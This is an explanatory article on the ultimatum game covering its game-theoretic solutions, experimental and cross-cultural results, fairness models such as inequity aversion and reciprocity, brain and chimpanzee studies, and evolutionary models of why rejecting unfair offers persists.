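# The ultimatum game: why people reject unfair offers, and when a policy of rejecting them pays

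## The game, the textbook prediction and how people play

The ultimatum game is a bargaining game for two players. The proposer starts with a sum of money, the pie, and offers part of it to the responder, who knows the size of the pie. If she accepts, she gets the offer and the proposer keeps the rest; if she rejects it, both get nothing. There is no haggling or second round. In most experiments the players never learn who their partner was, so neither can reward or punish the other afterwards.

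Economists have used the game since the late 1970s to test how far people pursue money alone, and anthropologists and psychologists have since taken it up. The responder's choice makes the game interesting. Someone who rejects $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to leave a stranger $8 poorer and gains no money in return, yet many people do it. Researchers have asked why, and whether a person whom others expect to reject low offers might end up better off.

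### The prediction

Suppose the proposer can divide $10 to the cent. Backward induction solves the game from the last move to the first, so it starts with the responder's choice. If the offer is one cent, accepting gives her one cent and rejecting gives her nothing, so a responder who wants only money accepts. She also accepts any larger offer. A proposer who can follow this logic has no reason to offer more than one cent, and keeps $9.99.

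If the proposer offers zero, the responder gets nothing whether she accepts or refuses. *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games* (Slonim and Roth, 1998) therefore gives two solutions. In one, the proposer offers the smallest unit and the responder accepts it but would have refused zero. In the other, the proposer offers zero and the responder accepts. The proposer takes practically everything in both.

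Falk's lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*, list the assumptions behind the argument. Both players know the rules, look ahead and care only about their own material payoff, and each knows this about the other. Rejecting a positive offer directly contradicts the assumption that the responder cares only about their own material payoff. A generous offer is weaker evidence against the proposer's selfishness, since a purely selfish proposer who fears rejection may also make one.

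### A fair equilibrium, and why theorists discard it

A smaller version of the game makes the strategic problem easier to see. The proposer still divides $10 but may offer only $5 or $2. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the remaining $5 or $8.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only their own. One such pair is the textbook outcome: the proposer offers $2 and the responder accepts whatever comes. But there are others. Suppose the responder plans to accept $5 and to reject $2 with probability *r*. Offering $5 then earns the proposer $5 for certain, while offering $2 earns him 8(1 − *r*) on average. He has no reason to switch to the low offer so long as

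8(1 − *r*) ≤ 5, that is, *r* ≥ 3/8.

The responder has no reason to change her plan either. She gets $5, and planning to reject $2 costs her nothing because nobody offers her $2. So fair offers are also a Nash equilibrium, provided she would reject a $2 offer at least three times in eight.

The proposer's calculation is the same if no responder randomizes but he meets a stranger from a population in which a share *r* always reject $2. If three in eight responders reject $2, offering $5 is as profitable for him as offering $2, and if more do, $5 is more profitable. Responders who would have accepted $2 then benefit too, because he offers $5 to everyone.

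The same construction works when the proposer has more offers to choose from. The responder sets a minimum acceptable offer, and the proposer offers exactly that. Every split of the pie is then a Nash equilibrium outcome, as Güth and Kocher (2013) note in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, so Nash equilibrium alone predicts very little here.

Theorists rule out some Nash equilibria by requiring subgame perfection. A Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect if every choice is also best at the point where it has to be made, including points that are never reached in equilibrium. A responder offered $2 earns $2 by accepting, but only 2(1 − *r*) dollars on average if she rejects with any probability *r* above zero, so she should accept. The fair equilibrium depends on her threat to reject low offers, which she would not want to carry out, and a proposer who sees this will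 make a low offer anyway.

Precommitment would change the result. To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to an action that one would not want to take when the moment comes. Suppose that before the proposer moves, the responder signs a contract that fines her $3 if she accepts $2. Accepting would then lose her $1, while rejecting would leave her at zero, so rejecting is her best choice. A proposer who has seen the contract offers $5. If the contract were secret, he would still offer $2, and she would reject it and get nothing. In the version with cents, a responder who could bind herself first would set her minimum at $9.99, leaving the proposer one cent.

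The advantage in the game goes to whoever can commit first. Under the ordinary rules that is the proposer, because his offer is final. The economist John Harsanyi, who described ultimatum games in 1961, defined them as bargaining in which one player can bind himself, under a heavy penalty, to insist on a fixed demand.

### The Cologne experiment

The German economist Werner Güth discussed the theory of ultimatum bargaining in 1976. He wanted the simplest strategic model of bargaining, to which he could later add rounds. According to Güth and Kocher, the experiment came about partly by luck. In September 1977, Güth's first month as a professor in Cologne, two colleagues ran a workshop for game theorists and social psychologists and offered money for experiments. Güth received 1,000 German marks, and two students helped him run the sessions.

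*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reports an experiment in which 21 pairs with no experience of the game divided sums of between 4 and 10 marks. According to Falk's summary of the data, proposers offered 37% of the sum on average, and seven of the 21 offered exactly half. When the same players played again a week later, the mean offer was 32%, only two proposers offered an even split, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

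In the second session, after a week to think, proposers made offers slightly closer to the textbook prediction, and almost a quarter of the pairs earned nothing. Güth and Kocher remark that some participants reasoned backwards from the last move, but usually failed to reach an agreement because they had not realised that the other side might find the resulting offer unacceptable.

Twenty-one pairs playing for a few marks provided limited evidence, and it was soon challenged. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton reported in 1985 on a two-round game in which players bargained over 100 pence. If the responder rejected the first offer, she could make a counteroffer, but over only 25 pence. Backward induction predicts an opening offer of about 25 pence. In the first game the most common offer was 50 pence, but when the former responders then played as proposers, it fell to 25, as predicted. Falk raises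 three doubts about this result. First, the instructions told players, in capitals, that they would be doing the experimenters a favour by maximising their winnings. Second, an offer of 25% is much less unfair than an offer of one penny, so people might have found the theoretical solution tolerable for reasons unrelated to theory. Third, swapping roles itself made the game fairer, since the former responders now had a turn in the stronger position.

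Güth and Reinhard Tietz tested whether the result arose because the predicted split was mild. They let the pie shrink to either a tenth or nine tenths of its size, which pushes the predicted split to about 90–10 one way or the other. When the predicted opening offer was 10%, the mean offer was 24% at first and 33% after players had swapped roles. When the predicted offer was 90%, the mean rose from 30% to 41%. Experience moved offers closer to an even split in both cases, and further from the prediction in the first.

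### Regularities among students

Later experiments, mostly with students, produced consistent results. In Falk's tally of 875 offers from several countries, 71% were between 40% and 50% of the pie, and fewer than 4% were below 20%. The mean offer in a typical study is between 40% and 50%, and the most common is half. Responders accept nearly all offers of half, but accept less often as offers get smaller. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues report in *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective* that responders reject about half of all 20% offers, and Güth and Kocher write that acceptance falls quickly towards zero for anything smaller.

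That figure of one half is well above the threshold of 3/8 in the two-offer game. A proposer who offers $2 to a responder of this kind earns $4 on average, against $5 for the even split. A selfish proposer and a fair one would therefore both choose the even split, so even splits alone are weak evidence of motive. The dictator game helps to separate the two motives because the recipient has no veto and gets whatever the proposer decides. Students in that game most often give nothing, and the mean is usually 20% to 30%. This suggests that much of what proposers offer in the ultimatum game is prudence, though some people give money away even when the recipient can't reject the offer.

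Proposers also seem to learn what local responders will accept. In 1991, Roth and colleagues ran ten rounds of the game in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo. In the first round, the most common offer was half in all four cities. By the tenth, it was still half in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana but had fallen to 40–45% in Tokyo and 40% in Jerusalem. Responders in Jerusalem were the most likely to accept an offer of any given size up to 60%, followed by those in Tokyo.

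### Earned roles and higher stakes

In the standard game the pie is a windfall, and neither player has done more than the other to deserve it, so an equal split looks natural. Güth and Tietz instead auctioned the roles. Players paid about twice as much to be proposer as to be responder, even splits almost disappeared, and responders got about a third of the pie, roughly in proportion to what they had paid. Hoffman and colleagues gave the proposer's role to the players who did better in a quiz, and offers fell there too. People still made sizable offers in both designs, but their idea of a fair share changed, evidently because it depends on how the players got their roles.

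For years, experiments found no evidence that people reject fewer unfair offers when more money is at stake, although one might expect them to, since turning down $2 costs so little. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith found no significant difference between games played for $10 and for $100. Lisa Cameron raised the stakes to 200,000 rupiah in Indonesia, about $100 when yearly income per head was some $670, and found that rejections did not depend on the stakes.

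These null results are weaker evidence than they seem, because proposers rarely make the low offers on which a difference would show. In Carpenter and colleagues' (2005) experiment, the mean offer was 45% of a $10 pie and 41% of a $100 pie. Responders rejected none of the 19 small-stakes offers and only one of the 20 large-stakes offers (10% of the pie), which is too few rejections to detect a change in the willingness to reject.

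Slonim and Roth got around the difficulty in Slovakia by having each subject play ten rounds against different partners, for sums worth about 2.5, 12.5 or 62.5 hours' wages. The first round alone showed no trend, but over all ten rounds, responders rejected 25.6% of offers below half at the lowest stakes, 16.0% at the middle level and 13.6% at the highest. Proposers in the higher-stakes games noticed this and lowered their offers as they gained experience.

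Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, ran the game in villages in Meghalaya, in north-eastern India. To draw out low offers, they told proposers in the instructions that a responder who wants to earn as much as possible should accept any positive amount. A summary of the study, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), reports that the sums to be split varied by a factor of 1,000, up to around a year's income. Responders rejected one offer in 24 at that level and more than a quarter of offers at the next level down, about a month's income.

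So people reject offers less often when rejecting costs them more money. The sceptic is right that people rarely turn down a fortune, though the evidence is only 24 trials, and the instructions had presented the game as being about money. But villagers turned down sums of around a fifth of a month's income, or about six days' pay, which is hard to explain if people reject only because the sums are trivial.

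### Fifteen small-scale societies

Nearly all of this evidence came from university students, who may be more like one another than like other people. The first sign of this came in 1996, when Joseph Henrich found that the Machiguenga, slash-and-burn farmers in the Peruvian Amazon, offered far less than students did. Henrich and colleagues then ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, horticulturalists, herders and small farmers. In their comparison, published in 2005, 564 pairs played once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages.

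Mean offers ranged from about 26% to 58% of the total. Responders' behavior varied at least as much, as a selection of data from Henrich and colleagues shows.

| Society | Pairs | Mean offer | Rejections, all offers | Rejections, offers of 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aché (Paraguay) | 51 | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 56 | 44% | 2 of 56 | no such offers |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 30 | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
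| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 25 | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 70 | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Mapuche (Chile) | 31 | 34% | 2 of 31 | 2 of 12 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 55 | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 21 | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |

More than three quarters of Machiguenga offers were below 30%, and responders rejected only one. Machiguenga responders thus came close to the selfish player of the textbook. The Hadza, who are foragers, also made low offers, but they rejected nearly half of those at 20% or less. This fits ethnographers' accounts of Hadza life, in which people share meat under pressure from gossip and ostracism and sometimes wait until dark to sneak it into camp. Au and Gnau proposers often offered more than half, and responders rejected those offers about as often as offers below half. A simple dislike of being short-changed would not explain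 why they rejected the larger offers. In Melanesian villages, a large gift puts the receiver in debt and in a subordinate position, and people often refuse one. Henrich and colleagues suggest that players brought this habit into the game.

Proposers did not behave as the textbook predicts in any society, even where responders did. For each society with enough rejections, the researchers estimated the offer that would have earned a proposer the most money. The actual mean offer was higher in all of these societies, and clearly higher in about half. Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain the gap. Among the Shona of Zimbabwe, proposers would have to be so averse to risk that they would trade a 50% chance of $9 for four cents. Pessimism about rejection is a better explanation, because in several groups the mean offer was just above the highest offer that a proposer could reasonably have feared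 would be rejected.

Two features of a society were associated with higher offers. The first, payoffs to cooperation, is how far people's livelihood depends on working with others outside the immediate family. The Machiguenga, whose families are almost self-sufficient, rank at the bottom, and the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who need large crews, rank at the top. The second, aggregate market integration, averages a society's ranks for market exchange, settlement size and political complexity. In the fitted equation, each step up in payoffs to cooperation adds 2.1 percentage points to the mean offer, and each step up in market integration adds 1.2. The equation predicts mean offers of about 34% for the Machiguenga and 52% for Lamalera, while the actual figures were 26% and 58%. Together the two measures account for 47% of the variance in mean offers between societies. They do not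 explain differences between individuals within a society, and sex, age, schooling and wealth did not consistently explain them either.

A regression on some fifteen societies deserves caution. The field researchers produced most of the rankings by standing in a line and changing places until everyone agreed on the order, and they say they cannot tell which way the causation runs. Some samples are tiny, with ten pairs each for the Kazakhs and the Torguud of Mongolia. Procedures also differed. Kim Hill explained the game to the Aché by comparing it to the way they share out the fat of game animals, which may have made them more generous, and the Lamalera players divided cigarettes because playing for cash would have looked like gambling.

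Differences in procedure alone can't explain the wide spread between societies. Using the same protocol, Henrich got mean offers of 26% from the Machiguenga and 48% from students in Los Angeles. In Ecuador, the Achuar and the Quichua live side by side and intermarry. John Patton paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same risk of rejection, but the Achuar offered 43% and the Quichua offered a quarter.

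Studies elsewhere have found a wider range of behaviour among responders. Henrich and Henrich's *Fairness Without Punishment* found that most people in two villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji would accept an offer of zero. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* reports that among Kenyan farmers, none would accept zero and almost half rejected an offer of 30%.

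## Why responders turn money down

A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 must want something else more than the $2. She might dislike ending up with less than the proposer, want to get back at someone who has treated her badly, or think that people should split the money evenly and be punished if they don't. All three motives lead to the same rejection in the ordinary game, so researchers have changed the game to tell them apart.

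### Disliking the gap

The best-known formal answer comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. They assume that some people are purely selfish and that others also feel inequity aversion, a dislike of any difference between their own payoff and another person's. In a two-player game, the utility of such a person is

U = own payoff − α·max(other − own, 0) − β·max(own − other, 0).

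Here α measures how much she minds being behind, and β measures how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, because most people mind being behind more. They also assume that β lies between 0 and 1, since someone with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead. They put no upper limit on α.

To find the minimum acceptable offer, write the offer as a share *s* of the pie. If *s* is below half, accepting leaves the responder behind by (1 − *s*) − *s* = 1 − 2*s*, so it gives her a utility of *s* − α(1 − 2*s*). Rejecting leaves both players with nothing, hence no gap and a utility of zero. She therefore accepts if *s* ≥ α(1 − 2*s*), which rearranges to

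*s* ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

With α = 1, the smallest offer she accepts is a third of the pie. An offer of $2 out of $10 puts her $6 behind and is worth 2 − 6 = −4 to her, so she rejects it. An offer of $4 puts her $2 behind and is worth 4 − 2 = 2, so she accepts it. The smallest offer she accepts rises with α but never reaches half the pie. Since β is below 1, she accepts every offer above half.

Fehr and Schmidt then chose a spread of α to match typical ultimatum results: 30% of people with α = 0, 30% with 0.5, 30% with 1 and 10% with 4. The lowest offers these groups accept are zero, 25%, 33% and 44% of the pie. A selfish proposer who knows this does best to offer a third. Nine responders in ten accept, so he keeps 60% of the pie on average, against 45% if he offers a quarter and 56% if he offers enough to satisfy everyone. Because Fehr and Schmidt picked the numbers to fit ultimatum results, the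 match doesn't test the model, so they looked for a test in games where people behave quite differently.

### Why competition produces unequal splits

Roth and colleagues ran a market game alongside their four-country ultimatum game. Nine proposers each made an offer to a single responder, who could accept or reject the highest one. Proposers whose offers failed got nothing. After five or six rounds, the responder was getting nearly all the money.

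Inequity aversion predicts this result whatever the values of α and β, so the result need not mean that people forget about fairness in a market. A proposer who holds back ends up with nothing while the responder and another proposer divide the pie, so he doesn't make the outcome any more equal. If he bids slightly more than his rivals, he gets what is left of the pie and comes out ahead of them instead of behind the winner. Every proposer can reason this way, so they outbid each other until they offer the responder the whole pie.

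Competition among responders favours the proposer instead. Güth, Marchand and Rullière had one proposer make an offer to five responders, and a random draw decided which of those who accepted would get it. By the fifth and last round, 71% of responders were willing to accept zero and the average offer had fallen to 15%. A responder who refuses while a rival accepts doesn't prevent an unequal split, and only drops out of the draw. Refusing restores equality only if all the others refuse too. The highest offer that responders can enforce is

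α / [(1 − β)(*n* − 1) + 2α + β],

where *n* is the number of players, including the proposer, and α and β are those of the least demanding responder. If every responder has α = 1 and β = 0, the figure falls from a third of the pie with one responder to a seventh with five. A single selfish responder brings it down to zero, and under Fehr and Schmidt's assumed spread, a group of five contains at least one with a probability of 83%.

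Selfish players would behave the same way, so these markets are no evidence that anyone dislikes inequity. But they do undermine the common argument that fairness motives can't be very strong if they disappear in markets. According to Fehr and Schmidt, people's dislike of inequity affects the outcome only where a single competitor can make the result more equal by destroying some of the surplus. They expect it to matter more in labour markets than in most markets for goods, since an underpaid worker can respond by working less.

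### The same offer with different alternatives

The inequity-aversion formula contains only the two payoffs, so a responder who follows it should treat an 8:2 split, with eight for the proposer and two for her, the same way however it came about. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested this with four small ultimatum games. The proposer could always offer 8:2, and the games differed only in what else he could offer.

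The table shows their rejection rates beside kindness ratings from a questionnaire given to 111 students in Zurich, reported in *A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006). The students imagined that someone was dividing 10 francs with them, and rated each division from −100 (most unkind) to +100 (most kind), given the other divisions the person could have chosen.

| What else the proposer could have offered | Kindness rating of 8:2 | Responders who rejected 8:2 |
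|---|---|---|
| 5:5 (in the questionnaire, among other offers) | −61 to −72 | 44% |
| 2:8 | −48 | 27% |
| Nothing else | −32 | 18% |
| 10:0 (in the questionnaire, only worse offers) | −9 | 9% |

Rejections were almost five times as common when the proposer had passed over an even split as when his only alternative was to take everything. Reciprocity explains this difference. A reciprocal person rewards kind treatment and punishes unkind treatment even when she has nothing to gain later, and she judges kindness partly by intentions. An 8:2 offer is a sign of greed if the proposer could have split evenly, but it may even look considerate if he would otherwise have had to leave her nothing. Inequity aversion and spite, the wish to lower another's payoff for its own sake, can't explain the difference, because the payoffs from accepting and rejecting were the same in all four games. But intentions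 can't be the whole explanation, because 18% of responders rejected 8:2 when the proposer had no choice.

Falk and Fischbacher build both concerns into their model. The kindness of an offer is the responder's payoff minus the proposer's, multiplied by an intention factor between 0 and 1. For an 8:2 offer, the difference is −6. If the proposer expects the responder to accept, her rejection costs him 8. The model multiplies his unkindness by this loss, so rejecting is worth 6 × 8 = 48 to her, times the intention factor, times the weight ρ that she puts on reciprocity. Accepting is worth 2. If he could have offered an even split, the intention factor is 1 and she rejects whenever ρ is above 1/24. If he had no alternative, the factor is smaller, and she rejects only if her ρ is larger.

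Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels have offered an explanation that doesn't depend on intentions. According to *Fairness in bargaining* (Bereby-Meyer and Niederle, 2005), their explanation is that people compare an offer with the most equal split available. An 8:2 offer falls short when 5:5 is possible, but it is the fairest offer available when the only alternative is 10:0. This explains why rejections were highest in the 5:5 game, but not why they differed among the other three games, in which no available split was more equal than 8:2. Those smaller differences may not be reliable, though. *Fairness overrides reputation* contrasts the 9% who rejected 8:2 in the 10:0 game with a later experiment by Matthias Sutter, in which almost 28% did.

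Bereby-Meyer and Niederle designed a cleaner test that kept the possible payoffs the same and changed only who received them. Ninety people played in groups of three. In one set of games, the proposer offered to split $10 between himself and the responder. If she rejected the offer, a passive third player received $0, $5 or $10, depending on the game. In the other set, the proposer offered to split $10 between the responder and the third player, and if she rejected the offer, the proposer received the rejection payment.

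Suppose the offer is $2 and the rejection payment is $10. In both sets, accepting gives the responder $2, one of the others $8 and the remaining player nothing, while rejecting gives her nothing and one of the others $10. If she cared only about how the money was distributed, she would decide the same way in both. But responders were more likely to reject low offers when the third player would get the payment than when the proposer would. They seem to have been reluctant to reward someone who had made a poor offer. A concern with intentions alone doesn't explain all the results, though. When the payment went to the third player, responders rejected more often if it was $5 than if it was zero, even though that player had done nothing kind or unkind. Raising it to $10 had no clear effect.

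Another way to separate revenge from a dislike of inequity is to make rejection useless for closing the gap. *Theories of Fairness and Reciprocity* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2000) reviews an experiment in which rejecting took two units from each player, so that rejecting 8:2 left them with 6:0, still six apart. An inequity-averse responder has no reason to reject such an offer. The rejection rate was 19%, compared with 56% under the ordinary rules. About a third of the usual rejections, then, seem to come from a wish to punish that doesn't depend on narrowing the gap. The rest could come from inequity aversion, or from people who would like to punish but don't find it worthwhile in the altered game, where giving up two units takes only two from the proposer instead of eight.

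Experimenters have also taken the choice away from the proposer. In a 1995 study by Sally Blount, responders accepted lower offers when a computer had generated them at random, but not when a neutral third party had chosen them. Fehr and Schmidt are wary of this study because Blount deceived some participants and had others decide in both roles. Theo Offerman avoided these problems in a related game and found that people were 67% more likely to cut an opponent's payoff when the opponent had made the harmful choice himself than when a computer had made it. Some people still retaliated after the computer's choice.

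### Norms and the pull of the even split

The even split also stands out in the Zurich questionnaire. The divider's kindness rating is highest when he gives everything away, and it falls by between 4 and 11 points for each franc he keeps, up to half. Between 5:5 and 6:4 it drops by 53 points, from +29 to −23. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for a solution that people can settle on without talking, because each expects the others to notice it too. Since any split of the pie can be a Nash equilibrium outcome, players need some shared idea of which one to expect, and half is the obvious candidate when nothing distinguishes the players.

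In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm because they have a conditional preference for doing so. A person prefers to comply if she expects enough others to comply and believes that enough others think she ought to and may punish her if she doesn't. Without those expectations, she may happily ignore the norm. Ken Binmore likewise treats fairness as a convention that people learn.

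Bicchieri's formal version resembles Fehr and Schmidt's but compares an offer with what the norm prescribes. If the norm prescribes an amount *N* and the responder's sensitivity to it is *k*, accepting a smaller offer *x* is worth *x* − *k*(*N* − *x*) to her. She rejects any offer below *kN*/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 1 and a norm of $5 out of $10, her minimum is $2.50. If both players think the proposer has earned a larger share and $4 is the proper offer, her minimum falls to $2. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, her minimum would stay the same because neither α nor the payoffs have changed.

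So the norm account predicts that people's behaviour will change with their expectations, even if the payoffs and the available offers stay the same. That fits the lower offers in experiments where proposers had won their role in a quiz or bought it at auction. It is also compatible with the Au and Gnau responders who refused offers of more than half, which nobody does in Fehr and Schmidt's model. But a theorist who may choose both *N* and *k* after seeing the data can explain nearly anything, so the expectations need to be measured or manipulated separately. Bicchieri and Erte Xiao manipulated dictators' expectations in 2009 by telling them what earlier players had done or had thought right. When the two conflicted, what others had done predicted the dictators' choices better. This is good evidence that generosity depends on expectations, but dictators face no veto, so it is weaker evidence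 about why responders reject offers.

People also pay to punish unfairness towards others. In a 2004 experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, a dictator had 100 points to share with someone who had none. An observer had 50 points and could spend them to punish the dictator, who lost three points for each one she spent. Almost two thirds of observers punished dictators who gave away less than half, and they punished more heavily when dictators gave less. The unfair split hadn't harmed the observers, which suggests that they were enforcing a norm.

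Inequity aversion can account for some of this punishment, however, because the observer has less than a dictator who keeps everything. Each point she spends narrows that gap by two points and reduces her lead over the recipient by one. In the three-player version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which averages over the other two players, this reduction in inequality is worth α + β/2 to her, so she punishes if that sum is more than the 1 point she gives up. Under the spread of α and β that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, no more than 40% of people would punish. The observed share is higher, so some observers were probably enforcing a norm, though the assumed spread is only a rough estimate.

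### What brain studies add

Alan Sanfey and colleagues (2003) scanned the brains of 19 people as they responded to splits of $10, some apparently from human partners and some from a computer. Unfair offers raised activity in the anterior insula, which researchers associate with disgust, pain and other unpleasant bodily states, and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which they associate with planning and self-control. The insula responded more strongly to unfair offers from people than to the same offers from the computer, and participants with a stronger insula response rejected more unfair offers.

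This suggests, but doesn't prove, that people reject offers out of emotion. A scan shows only which brain activity accompanies a decision, and the insula is active in so many situations that its activity doesn't identify the feeling. The comparison with the computer doesn't isolate the effect of intentions either, because rejecting a computer's offer takes no money from anyone else.

Daria Knoch and colleagues (2006) used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right or left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of 52 men, with sham stimulation for a control group, and then had them respond to offers of a share of 20 francs. Men with the right side disrupted were much more likely to accept the lowest offer, 4 francs, yet they judged it just as unfair as the others did. The right side therefore helps people act on their sense of unfairness at a cost to themselves. This is hard to reconcile with one interpretation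 of Sanfey's scans, that prefrontal activity restrains an angry urge to reject, because disrupting that activity should then have led to more rejections. The experiment doesn't show whether the men who rejected offers wanted equality, revenge or respect for a norm.

Molly Crockett and colleagues (2008) gave 20 volunteers a drink that temporarily lowers serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, and on another day a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was which. With lower serotonin, the volunteers rejected more unfair offers, although their mood didn't change and, as in Knoch's experiment, neither did their judgements of fairness. But serotonin acts throughout the brain, and the extra rejections could reflect a stronger wish to retaliate or less reluctance to harm someone.

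### Chimpanzees

If people reject unfair offers because of a very old social instinct, their closest relatives might reject them too. Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, had 11 chimpanzees in Leipzig play the four games that Falk and colleagues had used with people. The proposer chose between two trays of raisins and pulled one halfway towards the cages. The responder could then pull it the rest of the way so that both could eat. If the responder left it for a minute, the experimenter took the food away.

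Chimpanzee responders rejected 5% of 8:2 offers when the alternative was 5:5, 7% when it was 2:8, 11% when there was no alternative and 14% when it was 10:0. The differences were not statistically reliable, and they ran opposite to those among people. The chimpanzees also didn't seem angry. They showed displays or tantrums in less than 2% of trials, whereas the same animals had done so 40% of the time in an earlier study where food was taken from them.

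However, a chimpanzee may accept an offer for reasons unrelated to fairness. The responders rejected only 44% of offers that gave them nothing, and separate trials suggested that they often couldn't resist pulling. Having to wait a minute to reject an offer may also have led them to accept. Bueno-Guerra, Völter and colleagues, in *Bargaining in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, cite an experiment in which people who had to wait five minutes to reject an offer tended to accept anything so that they could get on to the next trial.

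Darby Proctor and colleagues (2013) seemed to find the opposite. Their proposers chose between two tokens. One was worth five pieces of food to the proposer and one to the partner, and the other was worth three to each. The partner accepted by handing the token to an experimenter. Proposers chose the equal token more often than in a comparison test where the partner was passive. The team concluded, as quoted in National Geographic, that "humans and chimpanzees show similar preferences regarding reward division".

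Joseph Henrich and Joan Silk objected that in two of the three pairs the shift towards equal offers was no greater than chance would produce. Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal, two of Proctor's co-authors, replied that proposers might have been anticipating a conflict. But no partner rejected a token, so the proposers had no refusals to learn from. The method may have discouraged refusals, since every token brought the partner some food and the experimenter was begging for the token.

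Bueno-Guerra and colleagues tried to address the objections to both designs. They tested six chimpanzees in four pairs, cut the waiting time to 15 seconds, included offers of zero and added a proper dictator game. Responders accepted every offer above zero. Proposers often chose the option that gave their partner more, but they became less generous over the sessions, which would be unexpected if they were trying to avoid rejection. The evidence about proposers remains unsettled because so few animals were tested. The evidence about responders is more consistent, and no chimpanzee in any of these experiments clearly refused food because its partner was getting more.

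## How rejection can survive learning and evolution, and work as a commitment

A responder who turns down $2 earns $2 less than one who accepts it. If people copy whoever earns more, or gradually drop habits that cost them money, rejection ought to die out, whatever the motive behind it. It may survive partly because mistakes cost the two players very different amounts. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, give the example of splitting €10. A responder who rejects €1 loses €1, but a proposer whose €1 offer is rejected by someone who would have accepted €2 loses the €8 he could have kept. Proposers therefore have much more reason to stop making low offers than responders have to stop rejecting them.

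### A race between proposers and responders

Suppose proposers from one large population play the $5-or-$2 game with responders from another. A share *x* of proposers offer $2 and the rest offer $5. All responders accept $5, but a share *r* reject $2. Accepters and rejecters earn different amounts only when they are offered $2, so accepters earn $2*x* more on average. As before, a low offer earns the proposer $8(1 − *r*) on average, while a high offer earns $5.

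Replicator dynamics are a model in which strategies that earn more than average become more common, at a rate proportional to their advantage. Here they give

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(3 − 8*r*) and d*r*/d*t* = −2*x*·*r*(1 − *r*).

The share of rejecters, *r*, always falls, but the decline slows toward zero as *x*, the share of low offers, approaches zero. Low offers become less common whenever *r* is above 3/8. The outcome depends on whether low offers die out before *r* falls below 3/8.

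Suppose half of responders reject low offers at the start. If 10% of proposers start by offering $2, low offers die out while about 43% of responders are still rejecters, and the process stops there. If 20% start by offering $2, the share of rejecters falls below 3/8 while about 9% of proposers are still making low offers. Low offers then earn proposers more, so they take over and rejecting dies out. Rejecting can therefore survive even though it never earns a responder more than accepting, but only from some starting points.

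The philosopher Brian Skyrms found the same dependence in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), using a model where each player takes both roles. If enough players start out making fair offers and rejecting greedy ones, they can persist alongside others who make fair offers but accept anything. If every strategy starts out equally common, the fair players die out. A few players who accept greedy offers and reject fair ones survive, because once the fair players are gone, nobody makes them an offer they would reject.

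### Noise and drift

Once nobody offers $2, the share of rejecters can drift, meaning that it changes by chance or error and selection doesn't reverse the change. But a few stray low offers would give accepters an advantage again, which might eliminate rejecting over a long enough time. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) tested this by adding noise to a model, so that a small fraction of each population keeps picking up strategies at random, for instance by confusing the game with another one.

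Noise among proposers brings back low offers, which favours accepting. But noise among responders pushes them towards an even mix of accepters and rejecters, which is enough to deter low offers in the $5-or-$2 game. In Gale and colleagues' two-offer game, which had slightly different payoffs, rejecting could survive if responders were more than about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers. The same calculation gives about 7.9 for the $5-or-$2 game. Only the ratio matters as long as both noise levels are small. If low offers earn proposers more than high ones even when half of responders reject them, this kind of noise can't sustain rejection.

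Gale and colleagues also simulated a fuller game with a pie of 40 units, starting from an even spread of strategies. The typical offer settled at 7 units when both populations were equally noisy, 9 when responders were ten times noisier, and 2 or 3 when proposers were ten times noisier. Responders are probably noisier than proposers when offers are low, because they have little at stake and so little reason to pay attention. When the simulation let noise depend on the stakes, the offer settled at 9 units, or 22.5% of the pie, in all 16 settings they tried. They ask readers not to remember that figure, since other assumptions about errors give other numbers.

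Hardly anyone rejects an offer once this model settles, because proposers have learned what responders will accept. The rejections that persist in experiments would have to come from an earlier stage of learning. Gale and colleagues suggest that people bring habits from everyday bargaining into the experiment. In everyday bargaining, power is more evenly divided, and refusing can protect a reputation or leave a shopper free to look elsewhere.

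In *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, Roth and Erev (1995) focus on that earlier stage. Their players don't need to know what anyone else earned. Each player has a propensity to use each strategy and chooses strategies in proportion to these propensities. When a strategy earns a payoff, the player adds that payoff to its propensity. A responder who accepts $2 reinforces her strategy by only 2, while a proposer whose $5 offer is accepted reinforces his by 5. As propensities grow, each new payoff matters less and learning slows. Responders may therefore still be willing to reject low offers when proposers have mostly stopped making them.

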